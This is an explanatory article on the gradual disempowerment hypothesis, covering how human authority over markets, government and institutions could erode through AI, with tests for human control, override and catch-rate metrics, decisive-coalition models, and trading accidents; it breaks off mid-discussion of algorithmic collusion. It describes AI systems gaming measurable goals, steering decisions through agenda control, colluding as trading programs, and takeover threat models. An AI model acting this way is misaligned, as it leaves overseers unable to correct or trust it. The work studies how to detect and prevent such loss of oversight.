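# Gradual loss of human authority to AI in markets, government, courts and media, and how it differs from ordinary automation

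## The argument that small advances in AI could weaken human authority

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society's main systems, such as the economy, government and culture, through many small steps in the use of artificial intelligence (AI), each reasonable on its own. This could happen without any AI turning against its makers. People would keep their offices, votes and legal powers, but those powers would matter less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) first circulated the main version of the argument in January 2025 and published it that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

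Suppose a city employs thirty officers to decide on building permits. In the first year, they get software that drafts letters to applicants, and they correct its drafts. A year later, the software also recommends a decision on each application. The officers check its recommendations closely for some months, find them mostly right, and start checking less. When four officers retire, the city does not replace them because the queue is short. Then a neighbouring city starts issuing permits overnight, and builders take their projects there. In response, the council lets the software approve routine applications by itself, and a year later it extends this to nearly all applications.

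Eventually a new council wins an election on a promise to favour small builders. It has the legal right to change the rules, but the officers who knew how the rules worked in practice have left, and the few who remain cannot tell which settings produce which decisions. The supplier also warns that any change will bring back a six-month queue, and the council drops the idea.

The city has clearly automated its permits, but that does not settle whether it has lost control of them. The same question arises when machines take over the work of markets, courts, ministries and newsrooms. People keep authority over an institution if they can still set its goals, overrule its decisions and change how it works. It is unclear how anyone would know if they lost that authority gradually.

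### The six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, restates in plain terms:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests today. They also produce wars and pollution, but under them people have on the whole become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.
2. Several things hold the systems to this rough service. Voting and consumer spending are among them, and so is the fact that the systems run on human labour and thought.
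3. Systems that rely less on human labour and thought, and more on AI, will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues the directions it gets more ruthlessly. Where those directions already depart from what is good for people, the gap widens.
5. Failure in one system makes failure in others more likely, since powerful economic actors, for example, can sway governments.
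6. People could therefore lose their influence over all these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The argument depends most on the third claim, which holds only if institutions treat people well largely because they need them. Someone who thinks institutions do so mainly because of law, habit and conscience can accept everything else on the list and still expect people to stay in charge of a highly automated society. The most relevant historical evidence is how states have treated citizens when they needed their work, taxes and military service, and when they did not.

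The fourth claim is older than the paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post widely cited in later work on the subject, Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make it far easier to reach goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. For example, a system that aims to reduce reported crime will, with enough trial and error, find ways to lower the figure without preventing any crime, such as suppressing complaints. Christiano thought that people would notice these failures and fix the measures for a while, until the fixes became too complicated for human reasoning. In the permit office, the measured goal would be the length of the queue, not the effect of the permits on the city.

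David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that humans could lose control even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow their operators' goals. He gives the example of clickbait. Its producers know it is clickbait, and many viewers regret the time they spend on it, but a producer who switches to long educational programmes loses viewers. If every producer had a perfectly obedient AI, the market would still reward clickbait, and the AI would help each of them make more of it.

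### Explicit and implicit control

The rest of the argument depends on the second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is influence that people exercise on purpose, for example by voting, suing, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit control is influence that people have, whether or not they intend or notice it, because an institution cannot run without their work, taxes or cooperation.

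People influence a city's coffee supply both as customers and as workers. Customers exercise explicit control when they switch cafés, and if enough of them do, they can change what importers buy. The supply also depends on pickers, lorry drivers, dockers, customs officers and café staff, who must be fed and willing to work. The trade therefore has to pay them, and they spend their wages in other trades with the same needs. Workers can also refuse instructions. For example, a docker who smells something wrong in a container may refuse to unload it, even if a manager tells them to.

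If machines did all the work in the coffee trade, from picking to pouring, customers could still choose between cafés as long as they had some source of income. But the trade would no longer need any particular person to be healthy or cooperative, and there would be no dockworkers who could refuse to handle the coffee.

Implicit control therefore seems more important than explicit control, because much explicit control depends on it. Duvenaud describes how being needed protects people: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Consumer choice requires income, which most people get from wages. A vote would still be legally binding if nobody's labour mattered, but its effect would then depend on whether officials and security forces, human or AI, chose to honour the result.

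Implicit control, the influence people have because institutions need them, is also harder to see than votes and purchases, which leave records. It shows up mostly as things that institutions refrain from doing. No large society has ever run without the work of most of its members, so nobody has been able to observe one where this influence is missing. The lack of such a case could explain why people overlook implicit control, which supports the argument, but it also weakens the argument by making it difficult to establish how strong that control is.

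### Why institutions would keep delegating

Competition is one reason people might not stop before matters went too far. Duvenaud imagines a time when machines operate on patients more safely than surgeons do. A hospital that insisted on a human surgeon, out of loyalty to the profession or to human beings in general, would look reckless, much as if it had let a child operate. Even people who want to keep humans in important roles would then have good reasons to remove them in particular cases.

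*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the large-scale harms that AI could cause, describes how competition could weaken human authority over a whole economy. In its fictional "production web", companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them, and firms that keep human workers cannot match automated firms' prices. Fast companies also prefer to deal with other fast companies, so automated firms increasingly trade with each other. Eventually, mines, builders, freight companies and factories supply one another and need nothing from outside. By then, none of these companies has a commercial reason to look after people, and people depend on their products too heavily to shut them down.

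The pressure is stronger because AI models are cheap to copy. Raising and training a new surgeon takes decades, but a company with one capable AI model can run another copy for the price of the computing. When demand jumps, AI labour can therefore expand within days, rather than the years human labour needs.

Regulation also lags behind. Rules on working hours, dismissal and minimum pay raise the cost of employing a person, but no similar rules apply to a program that does the same job. Critch and Russell noted in 2023 that American law requires testing and record-keeping from food and drug producers, but that no American regulator had comparable reach over algorithms. In their story, auditors try to inspect the automated companies but learn little because the companies leave no paper trail that a human can follow.

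Investment in human skills can also fall before machines are good enough to replace anyone, because investors and students act on what they expect. Duvenaud suggests that investors will see less reason to fund universities and training if the workers they produce will earn a lower return than machines. Fewer people then acquire the skills, which makes delegation more attractive and leaves fewer people able to check the machines or take the work back. Of the four pressures, this may be the hardest to reverse, because the imaginary council could quickly cancel its software contract but would have no trained officers to hire.

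People might see the danger and still fail to avert it. Duvenaud compares the situation to the approach of a world war. Everyone can see such a war coming, but each country's precautions may hasten it. He also thinks AI advisers could make coordination easier, and that it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

### Poorer in influence or poorer outright

In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while their living standards hold steady or even rise. In absolute disempowerment, people become worse off than before and may eventually be unable to secure land, energy or food.

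Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and to feel pleasant, possibly for a long time. Services get cheaper and better, and people enjoy comfortable homes while a machine economy grows around them. The frightening phase comes after that economy has doubled many times, when some basic resource becomes scarce again and people have to compete with machines for it. By then, an acre that keeps one household in comfort might support millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might see the household as a selfish waste.

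He offers the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed the new wealth. By his own account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so the comparison supports a relative loss much better than an absolute one. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting some small income from the machine economy forever.

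People could live comfortably and still have permanently lost their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority after losing any real influence. It counts their disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic way of ever regaining that influence. The permit office does not meet this condition, because its council could still win back control, though doing so would mean some years of long queues and angry builders.

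Whether relative disempowerment would be bad is debatable. 80,000 Hours grants that a society of happy people managed by benevolent AI might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to cede the future to AI. It is concerned about an unintentional handover that few people would have endorsed.

### How it differs from takeovers, coups and collapse

The more familiar scenario in writing on AI risk is a sudden takeover, in which a very capable system escapes control and quickly defeats humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. The gradual account, unlike a takeover, has no adversary or moment of failure. Christiano doubted that people would agree at any single point that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

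Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, wear down a society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups hers with that of Kulveit and colleagues. Both scenarios proceed by small steps, but Kasirzadeh's ends with systems breaking down. Disempowerment can happen without a breakdown, even while the economy grows quickly and public services work well, so someone who watched only for fragility could miss it.

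A seizure of power by a few people also differs from a gradual loss of authority because particular people carry it out and benefit from it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the result as the political disempowerment of almost all humans, and to those who lose power, the two outcomes might feel much the same. But after a seizure a few people would still control institutions, while in the gradual case even chief executives and ministers may find that they can no longer change course.

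Duvenaud thinks the most likely sequence is a period of gradual disempowerment followed by something faster, such as a coup, once armed forces need few soldiers who could refuse an order. He says the paper was meant to show that a similar loss of control could happen through business as usual, without a coup.

### A hypothesis without measurements

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, based on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparison. They do not measure how much influence people have over any institution today, or whether it has fallen, though they propose that others develop ways to do so. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on the problem, says it feels very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are, and Duvenaud calls the later stages "very fuzzy and far into the future".

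The idea still reached a general audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Duvenaud has said that gradual disempowerment is "sort of happening in a few small ways already". This claim is about the present, so it can be checked against evidence from particular institutions.

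## How to tell a loss of human control from ordinary automation

People have not necessarily lost authority when a machine takes over a human job or when no human reviews its work. Lift operators used to work a lever to stop the car at the floor each passenger asked for. Push-button controls have replaced nearly all of them, and nobody reviews the lift's stops, but it would be odd to say that people have lost control of lifts.

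In ordinary automation, a machine takes over a task while people keep the power to set its aim, overrule it and stop using it. Six questions help establish whether people still have that power. For a lift without an operator, the answers to all six indicate that they do.

| Test | Question | A lift without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Do people change the system's decisions, and rightly? | Passengers can pick another floor or hold the doors, and the caretaker can switch the lift off. |
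| Time | Do they have long enough to judge? | The lift waits until someone presses a button. |
| Options | Who chose the alternatives they see? | The people who run the building decide which floors the buttons offer. |
| Appeal | Can an affected person reach a human with power to change the result? | A trapped passenger can call someone who will send an engineer. |
| Return | Could the institution work without the system? | People can use the stairs, and a new operator could learn the old job quickly. |
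| Response | Do outcomes still follow when people change what they want? | If tenants want a floor closed at night, the caretaker changes a setting and the lift skips it. |

The emergency brake is a harder case for the Time test. If the car moves too fast, the brake grips the rails before any passenger could decide what to do. But engineers had plenty of time to choose the speed that triggers it, and inspectors can check that it works as they intended. People can keep authority over a machine that acts faster than they can think, as long as they chose its rule beforehand and can still change it.

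Many institutions will pass some tests and fail or only partly pass others. Return and Response seem to matter most for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. As long as people can redirect a system and manage without it, they can also repair a poor appeals process or give reviewers more time. If they lose both powers, they may keep correcting individual decisions for years without being able to change the institution's direction.

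### How an institution can fail

Hiring shows how a person can take part in a decision without making it. *Meaningful human involvement*, by Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), compares two candidates for the same job. A manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects the other candidate with one click because an automated process produced a low score. The manager formally decided both cases, but exercised judgement only in the first. Decisions like the second may be common. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its dealings with more than thirty employers. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, lists as a key finding that employers often rely solely on automated tools without effective human oversight.

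The manager's click also affects the candidate's right of appeal. When a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 entitles that person to information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result. An employer who counts that click as meaningful human involvement may conclude that these safeguards do not apply. In a draft impact assessment of May 2026, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

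Reviewers may also lack time. Someone who has to clear 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little if a case file takes ten minutes to read. Staff cuts make this worse, according to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture whose view Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Incentives also matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers must know they are allowed to override a system, and that doing so must not damage their careers when managers judge them on how many cases they clear.

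The Return test depends on skills that people may lose without noticing. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) considers pathologists who let AI handle the routine part of examining smears under a microscope. As they look at fewer ordinary samples, they may lose the trained eye they need to recognise when the AI is wrong. If that happens, the hospital can no longer do without the system, and the doctors' power to overrule the AI becomes less useful. The paper predicts this loss of skill but does not measure it.

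An institution can do well on Override and still fail on Response. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a condition called tracking, which holds when a system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. In the imaginary permit office, tracking failed because the new council could not get the software to favour small builders, even if the remaining officers could correct individual bad permits. A second condition, tracing, requires that someone who understood the system and could influence it can be held responsible for what it does.

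### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate, the share of a system's decisions or recommendations that people change, is the easiest of these things to count. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux lists the rate among the warning signs he would watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how wide the AI's authority has become. Taken alone, though, the rate can be the same in a failing office as in an excellent one.

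In each of two hypothetical offices, AI makes 1,000 decisions and human reviewers change ten of them, eight rightly and two wrongly, so both offices have an override rate of 1%. In the first office, 50 of the AI's decisions are wrong. The reviewers correct eight of them, so their catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, is 16%. In the second office, only nine of the AI's decisions are wrong, so correcting eight gives a catch rate of 89%. Including the two good decisions that reviewers spoil in each office, the first sends out 44 wrong decisions and the second sends out three.

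A falling override rate is ambiguous for the same reason. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

The catch rate also has a weakness, because a reviewer who reversed every decision would catch every error. It needs a companion figure, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two with signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well someone tells a signal from noise. If H is the catch rate and F is the share of correct decisions wrongly changed, the reviewer's sensitivity is

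d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. F is roughly 0.2% in both offices, which becomes −2.9. The first office's sensitivity is therefore about 1.9 and the second's about 4.1. A reviewer who changed decisions at random would score zero, however many they changed.

The same theory gives a rule for when a reviewer should step in. Suppose missing an error does as much harm as spoiling a good decision. In the first office, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a reviewer should change a decision only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the decision is wrong as when it is right. In the second office, the threshold is about 110 times. Sensible reviewers will therefore intervene less as the AI improves, and an override rate close to zero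 could be correct. The threshold drops when missed errors do more harm. If wrongly refusing a permit did 19 times as much harm as a needless correction, reviewers in the first office should act whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error.

### Automation bias

People do not usually apply such a rule. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users of older automated systems, in settings such as aviation, overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. The report also finds evidence of the bias in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

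An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that some groups are also more likely than others to follow incorrect AI advice. Members of the American public followed it in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Something about the cadets seems to have made them less likely to do so, but comparing two existing groups cannot show whether it was their training or the kind of person the academy admits. The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice. In an office, many harmful failures would instead happen because the software failed to flag a problem and nobody checked.

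To separate bias from reasonable trust, researchers need to know what people would have decided on their own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's recommendation, and calculates how often people gave way when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Someone who gives way equally often in both cases is not judging the advice. Boudreaux uses a personal version of this method. He writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it produces.

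The EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that providers may treat this as a duty to put up a notice, and points to the opposite danger that overseers will learn to distrust good advice. Providers may even have a reason to encourage that distrust, because the law aims to prevent harm from AI and an overseer who corrects too much seems to serve that aim better than one who corrects too little. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) makes the requirement more practical by asking whether the overseer sees several alternatives or a single prediction, and whether they can adjust a ranking in cases other than the few exceptions the designers foresaw.

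### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An office knows how many decisions its reviewers changed, but rarely how many they should have changed. The first imaginary office would have to recheck all 1,000 decisions to find its 50 errors. The problem is worse at airports, because almost no bags contain a bomb, so a screener who has never found one could be either careful or inattentive.

In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system for airport screeners called Threat Image Projection. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the system shows screeners fictional images of guns and other threats at random throughout their shift and records how they respond. Because the airport knows which images are fictional, it can calculate what share of them each screener catches. The images also keep screeners alert, since they tend to miss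 more threats when threats are rare.

An office could similarly take 100 old applications whose correct outcome experts have already settled, attach a wrong recommendation to each and mix them in with the day's work. It would have to withdraw them before any false result reached an applicant. If reviewers corrected 16, the estimated catch rate would be 16%, though allowing for chance, the true rate would probably lie between about 10% and 24%. The ICO's *Human review* recommends a related exercise it calls mystery shopping, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. It also advises organisations to log each override and the reviewer's reasons.

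Planted errors will make reviewers look better than they are if they are easier to spot than real ones, or if the sudden rise in errors makes reviewers more watchful. The method also works only where there is an agreed right answer. Experts can usually say whether a permit application met the rules, but they may not agree on which news story should go at the top of a page. Where there is no agreed answer, assessors have to rely more on the remaining tests.

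### Counting who can settle a decision

Catch rates are useful when AI proposes and a person checks, but less so when several people and machines decide together. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) approach that problem through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle an outcome if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

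Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them over time. They also identify three ways people can lose power. Organisations may remove humans from decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement. AI systems may gain their own decision-making power and so join decisive coalitions. Or AI may gain agenda control, the power to determine which options reach the people who decide.

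For example, a panel of five people might decide by majority. Any three members who agree can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three. AI could then replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
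| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A five-member panel that decides by majority always has ten possible three-member majorities, so replacing humans with AI changes only who is in them. Replacing the humans one at a time has uneven effects. The first replacement cuts the number of all-human majorities from ten to four. The second leaves only one, so the three remaining humans can outvote the AI members only if they all agree. After the third, the two remaining humans can no longer win without an AI member's vote, while the three AI members can outvote them.

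The other two metrics would change if the city instead cut the panel from five people to three and appointed no AI. The number of minimal coalitions would fall from ten to three, and their size from three members to two. Fewer people would have to agree on a decision, though all of them would still be human.

Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, so nobody outside it could settle anything without it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state if AI held the power: the AI systems would have to choose to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Identifying this danger requires knowing who the coalition's members are and who can replace them, as well as how many coalitions there are.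 A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all its jurors, and a human dictator is a coalition of one.

That last point limits what any count of seats can show. If the city council can dismiss the panel's AI members tomorrow, the table overstates what people have lost, because they still hold authority through the council. But the table could also understate the AI members' influence, because three copies of the same model may vote together almost every time, while three humans seldom do. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which amounts to a Return test. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess such effects when new models come out.

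### What a count of voters misses

Suppose all five members of the panel are human again and have to choose a site for a school. An AI system picks three of the 100 possible sites for them to vote on. All ten minimal decisive coalitions are human, as they were before the panel used the system.

Suppose the five members would all rank the 100 sites in the same order. The AI could get them to choose their 98th choice by offering it with only the 99th and 100th. It could secure any site except the bottom two this way without casting a vote, and the panel's decision would be unanimous every time. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms, since the members would not know about the options the AI had left out.

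A shortlist drawn up by software could go wrong even if the software had no goals of its own. If it ranked sites by building cost because cost is easy to measure, it might drop every site that children could walk to. Human clerks have always drawn up shortlists too, sometimes with their own preferences in mind. The Options test is whether the panel chose the criteria, can see what the AI discarded and can put a site back.

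A panel could also test the shortlist by adding one site chosen at random from the 97 the AI rejected. If the AI had found the members' three favourites, they would never choose the extra site. If it had picked its three at random, the extra site would win about a quarter of the time. If the extra site won more often than that, it would suggest that the AI was selecting against what the members wanted.

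### Did people ever have control?

One reasonable objection is that gradual disempowerment means losing control that people never had. Courts and property rights can prevent a majority of voters in a democracy from closing a particular data centre, and no one sets the price of bread. Companies broke laws and rich people bought influence long before AI.

The six tests do not require complete control. Nobody can overrule the price of bread, but if enough customers switch to rye, bakers will make more rye, so the market passes the Response test. When a court stops voters from closing a data centre, other people have overruled them under a law that a legislature can amend. Power in such cases is unequal, often very much so, but some people still hold it. The hypothesis describes a further change, after which even judges, legislators and company directors could not alter the outcome.

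The objection does make the hypothesis harder to prove, because showing that AI has weakened human authority requires knowing how the institution performed before. If appeals to a human official used to take two years and nearly always failed, software that rejects nearly all appeals has taken little away from the people who appeal. Few institutions measured how often their human staff caught errors, so many comparisons will have to rely on weaker evidence. The institutions that were already the least responsive may also be the most exposed, since an agency that ignores complaints has fewer ways to find out that its new software is at fault.

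### Would slow adoption keep people in charge?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect the effects of AI to arrive over decades, only as fast as organisations can change. This is a reason to doubt the later stages of the hypothesis. They cite electricity as a precedent. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists similar obstacles that slow AI's economic effects: the need to build products, reorganise workflows and deal with regulation.

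In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this long chain between a new capability and its effects gives people many places to intervene. They also distinguish between a tool being available and people using it. For example, they write that in 2025 fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out.

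In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, so their current view does not depend on AI being weak. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of the transformation. But they also say institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed.

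Slow adoption would help, mainly by giving people time to measure what is happening and change course. But it would not by itself keep them in charge, because the hypothesis does not depend on rapid change. The permit office lost its officers over years, and each year's change was small enough for the organisation to absorb. If organisations adapt to AI by letting their own expertise go, they would lose control through the same process that Kapoor and colleagues think slows adoption.

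The two sides partly agree about human review. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, the person will usually end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer other forms of control. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, monitors can call in a person when something unusual happens, and circuit breakers can stop the system when it crosses a limit. Lifts are controlled in much the same way. An institution where people never override the AI could therefore still pass the tests for human control, provided that its auditors catch errors and someone has the power to act on what they find.

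The remaining disagreement is about incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo combined a cautious approach with commercial success and its rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. As a counterexample, they note that social media companies faced much less pressure, because social harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm and regulators were slow to act. This suggests that markets will protect human authority best where mistakes are visible and expensive for whoever runs the system, as car crashes are. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant because of a low score is usually neither visible nor expensive.

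Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, organisations will have to employ more people with the time, skill and power to overrule their systems, and this can be checked. The Agriculture Department official's complaint suggests the opposite is happening, though it concerns one department after a round of cuts.

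## Stock and futures trading

Exchanges have used automatic limits and circuit breakers for decades, so trading has the longest record of the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to human review of every action. Machines now carry out most of the steps between an investor's decision and a completed trade.

Suppose a pension fund decides to sell a million shares in one company. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so the fund uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, the investor only has to pick an algorithm from a drop-down menu, set its duration, its maximum share of total trading and how much of the order others can see, and then click "OK". The program sets the timing and price of each small order. The broker's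 software checks the order against preset limits, and the exchange's computers match it with the best price on the other side. The buyer is often another program, run by a market maker, a firm that offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it.

People still decide what the fund should own, how much risk each firm may take and what rules the exchange applies. Australia's market regulator, ASIC (2025), estimates that algorithms account for about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares and 94% in futures on its main share index, but only 46% in futures on three-year government bonds. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now.)

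These percentages overstate how much decision-making people have given up. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the EU counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any one parameter of an order, even when people intervene. The pension fund's sale would therefore count, although people chose to make it. Accidents are more informative, because they show who could stop the trading systems.

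### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Nearly five months later, staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the share-market regulator, published the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which attributed much of the plunge to a single order.

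A mutual fund wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund chose an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same fund had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price and time.

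High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding large positions for long, so they soon resold the contracts, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling inflated the trading volume, which the fund's algorithm used to decide how much to sell. If fast traders resold the same 1,000 contracts ten times in a minute, they added 10,000 to the volume, and the algorithm would sell 900 more even though no new investor wanted any.

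Just after 2:45 p.m. in New York, sales of 1,100 contracts drove the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that the pause was meant to let more buyers and sellers come in. They did, and the price steadied and began to rise.

Five seconds is far too short for a person to understand a market with, by Duffy's count, 9,000 active user IDs. The pause started automatically, using a trigger that people had chosen beforehand.

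Individual shares had no equivalent halt across all exchanges, and many of them kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop after a large price move so that staff could assess the situation. Each firm's pause was sensible, but together the pauses made the fall worse because they removed many of the buyers while the market was still open. Some sell orders then met only placeholder bids that market makers had never expected anyone to accept, and shares in large companies sold for a penny.

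After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades that they deemed erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge, so a sale at half the earlier price still stood.

Regulators can halt trading much faster than they can explain what happened in a market. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some market participants doubted the official explanation of the fast traders' role. In 2015 American authorities also charged a London trader with manipulating the same futures contract that day.

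### Halts, price bands and checks on orders

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first new rule, introduced within weeks of the crash, which required all American exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Because the halt applied to every exchange at once, staff could investigate without leaving the market open and short of buyers.

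Price bands later replaced this rule. Under the system the SEC approved in 2012, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5% of their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The bands prevent trades like the penny trades of 2010, which is better for investors than asking an exchange to cancel them afterward.

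Regulators also revised the rules for halting the whole share market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days. Fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news, speak to colleagues and withdraw orders they no longer want.

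The SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to control the risks of orders before they reach the exchange, for example by blocking any order that would take a customer past a preset limit. This gives people a veto, which they exercise in advance by setting the limits. Australian rules go further and require firms trading shares to control their order filters directly and to have a "kill switch" that immediately suspends automated orders. ASIC, the Australian regulator, can also order a firm to stop automated trading.

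A veto of this kind works only if the firm connects it to its trading system. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, began using new code that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. While handling 212 small customer orders, its system sent millions of orders over 45 minutes. The SEC found that the orders produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks and that Knight lost over $460 million.

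Knight's staff had the legal right to stop the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the orders kept flowing. They made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not automatically stop orders when the firm exceeded its limits. Knight paid a $12 million fine in the SEC's first enforcement of the market access rule.

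Neither accident shows that automation has made prices less stable in general. CFTC staff studied six years of trading in thirty heavily traded futures contracts and found that automated orders increased with little effect on long-term volatility, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Finds Increasing Use of Automated Orders for Futures Contracts*. But the study did not focus on movements within a day, and both accidents lasted less than an hour.

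### Programs that learn to trade less aggressively

Halts and price bands respond to sudden moves, so they would not catch a market that worked slightly badly all the time. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) explored this possibility by simulation in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to $108 and each gains $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each gains $18,000. The extra profit comes at the expense of whoever sold to them, and the price ends further from what the share is worth. But a trader who bought 4,500 while the other bought 3,000 would gain $20,250, so restraint normally requires some kind of agreement.

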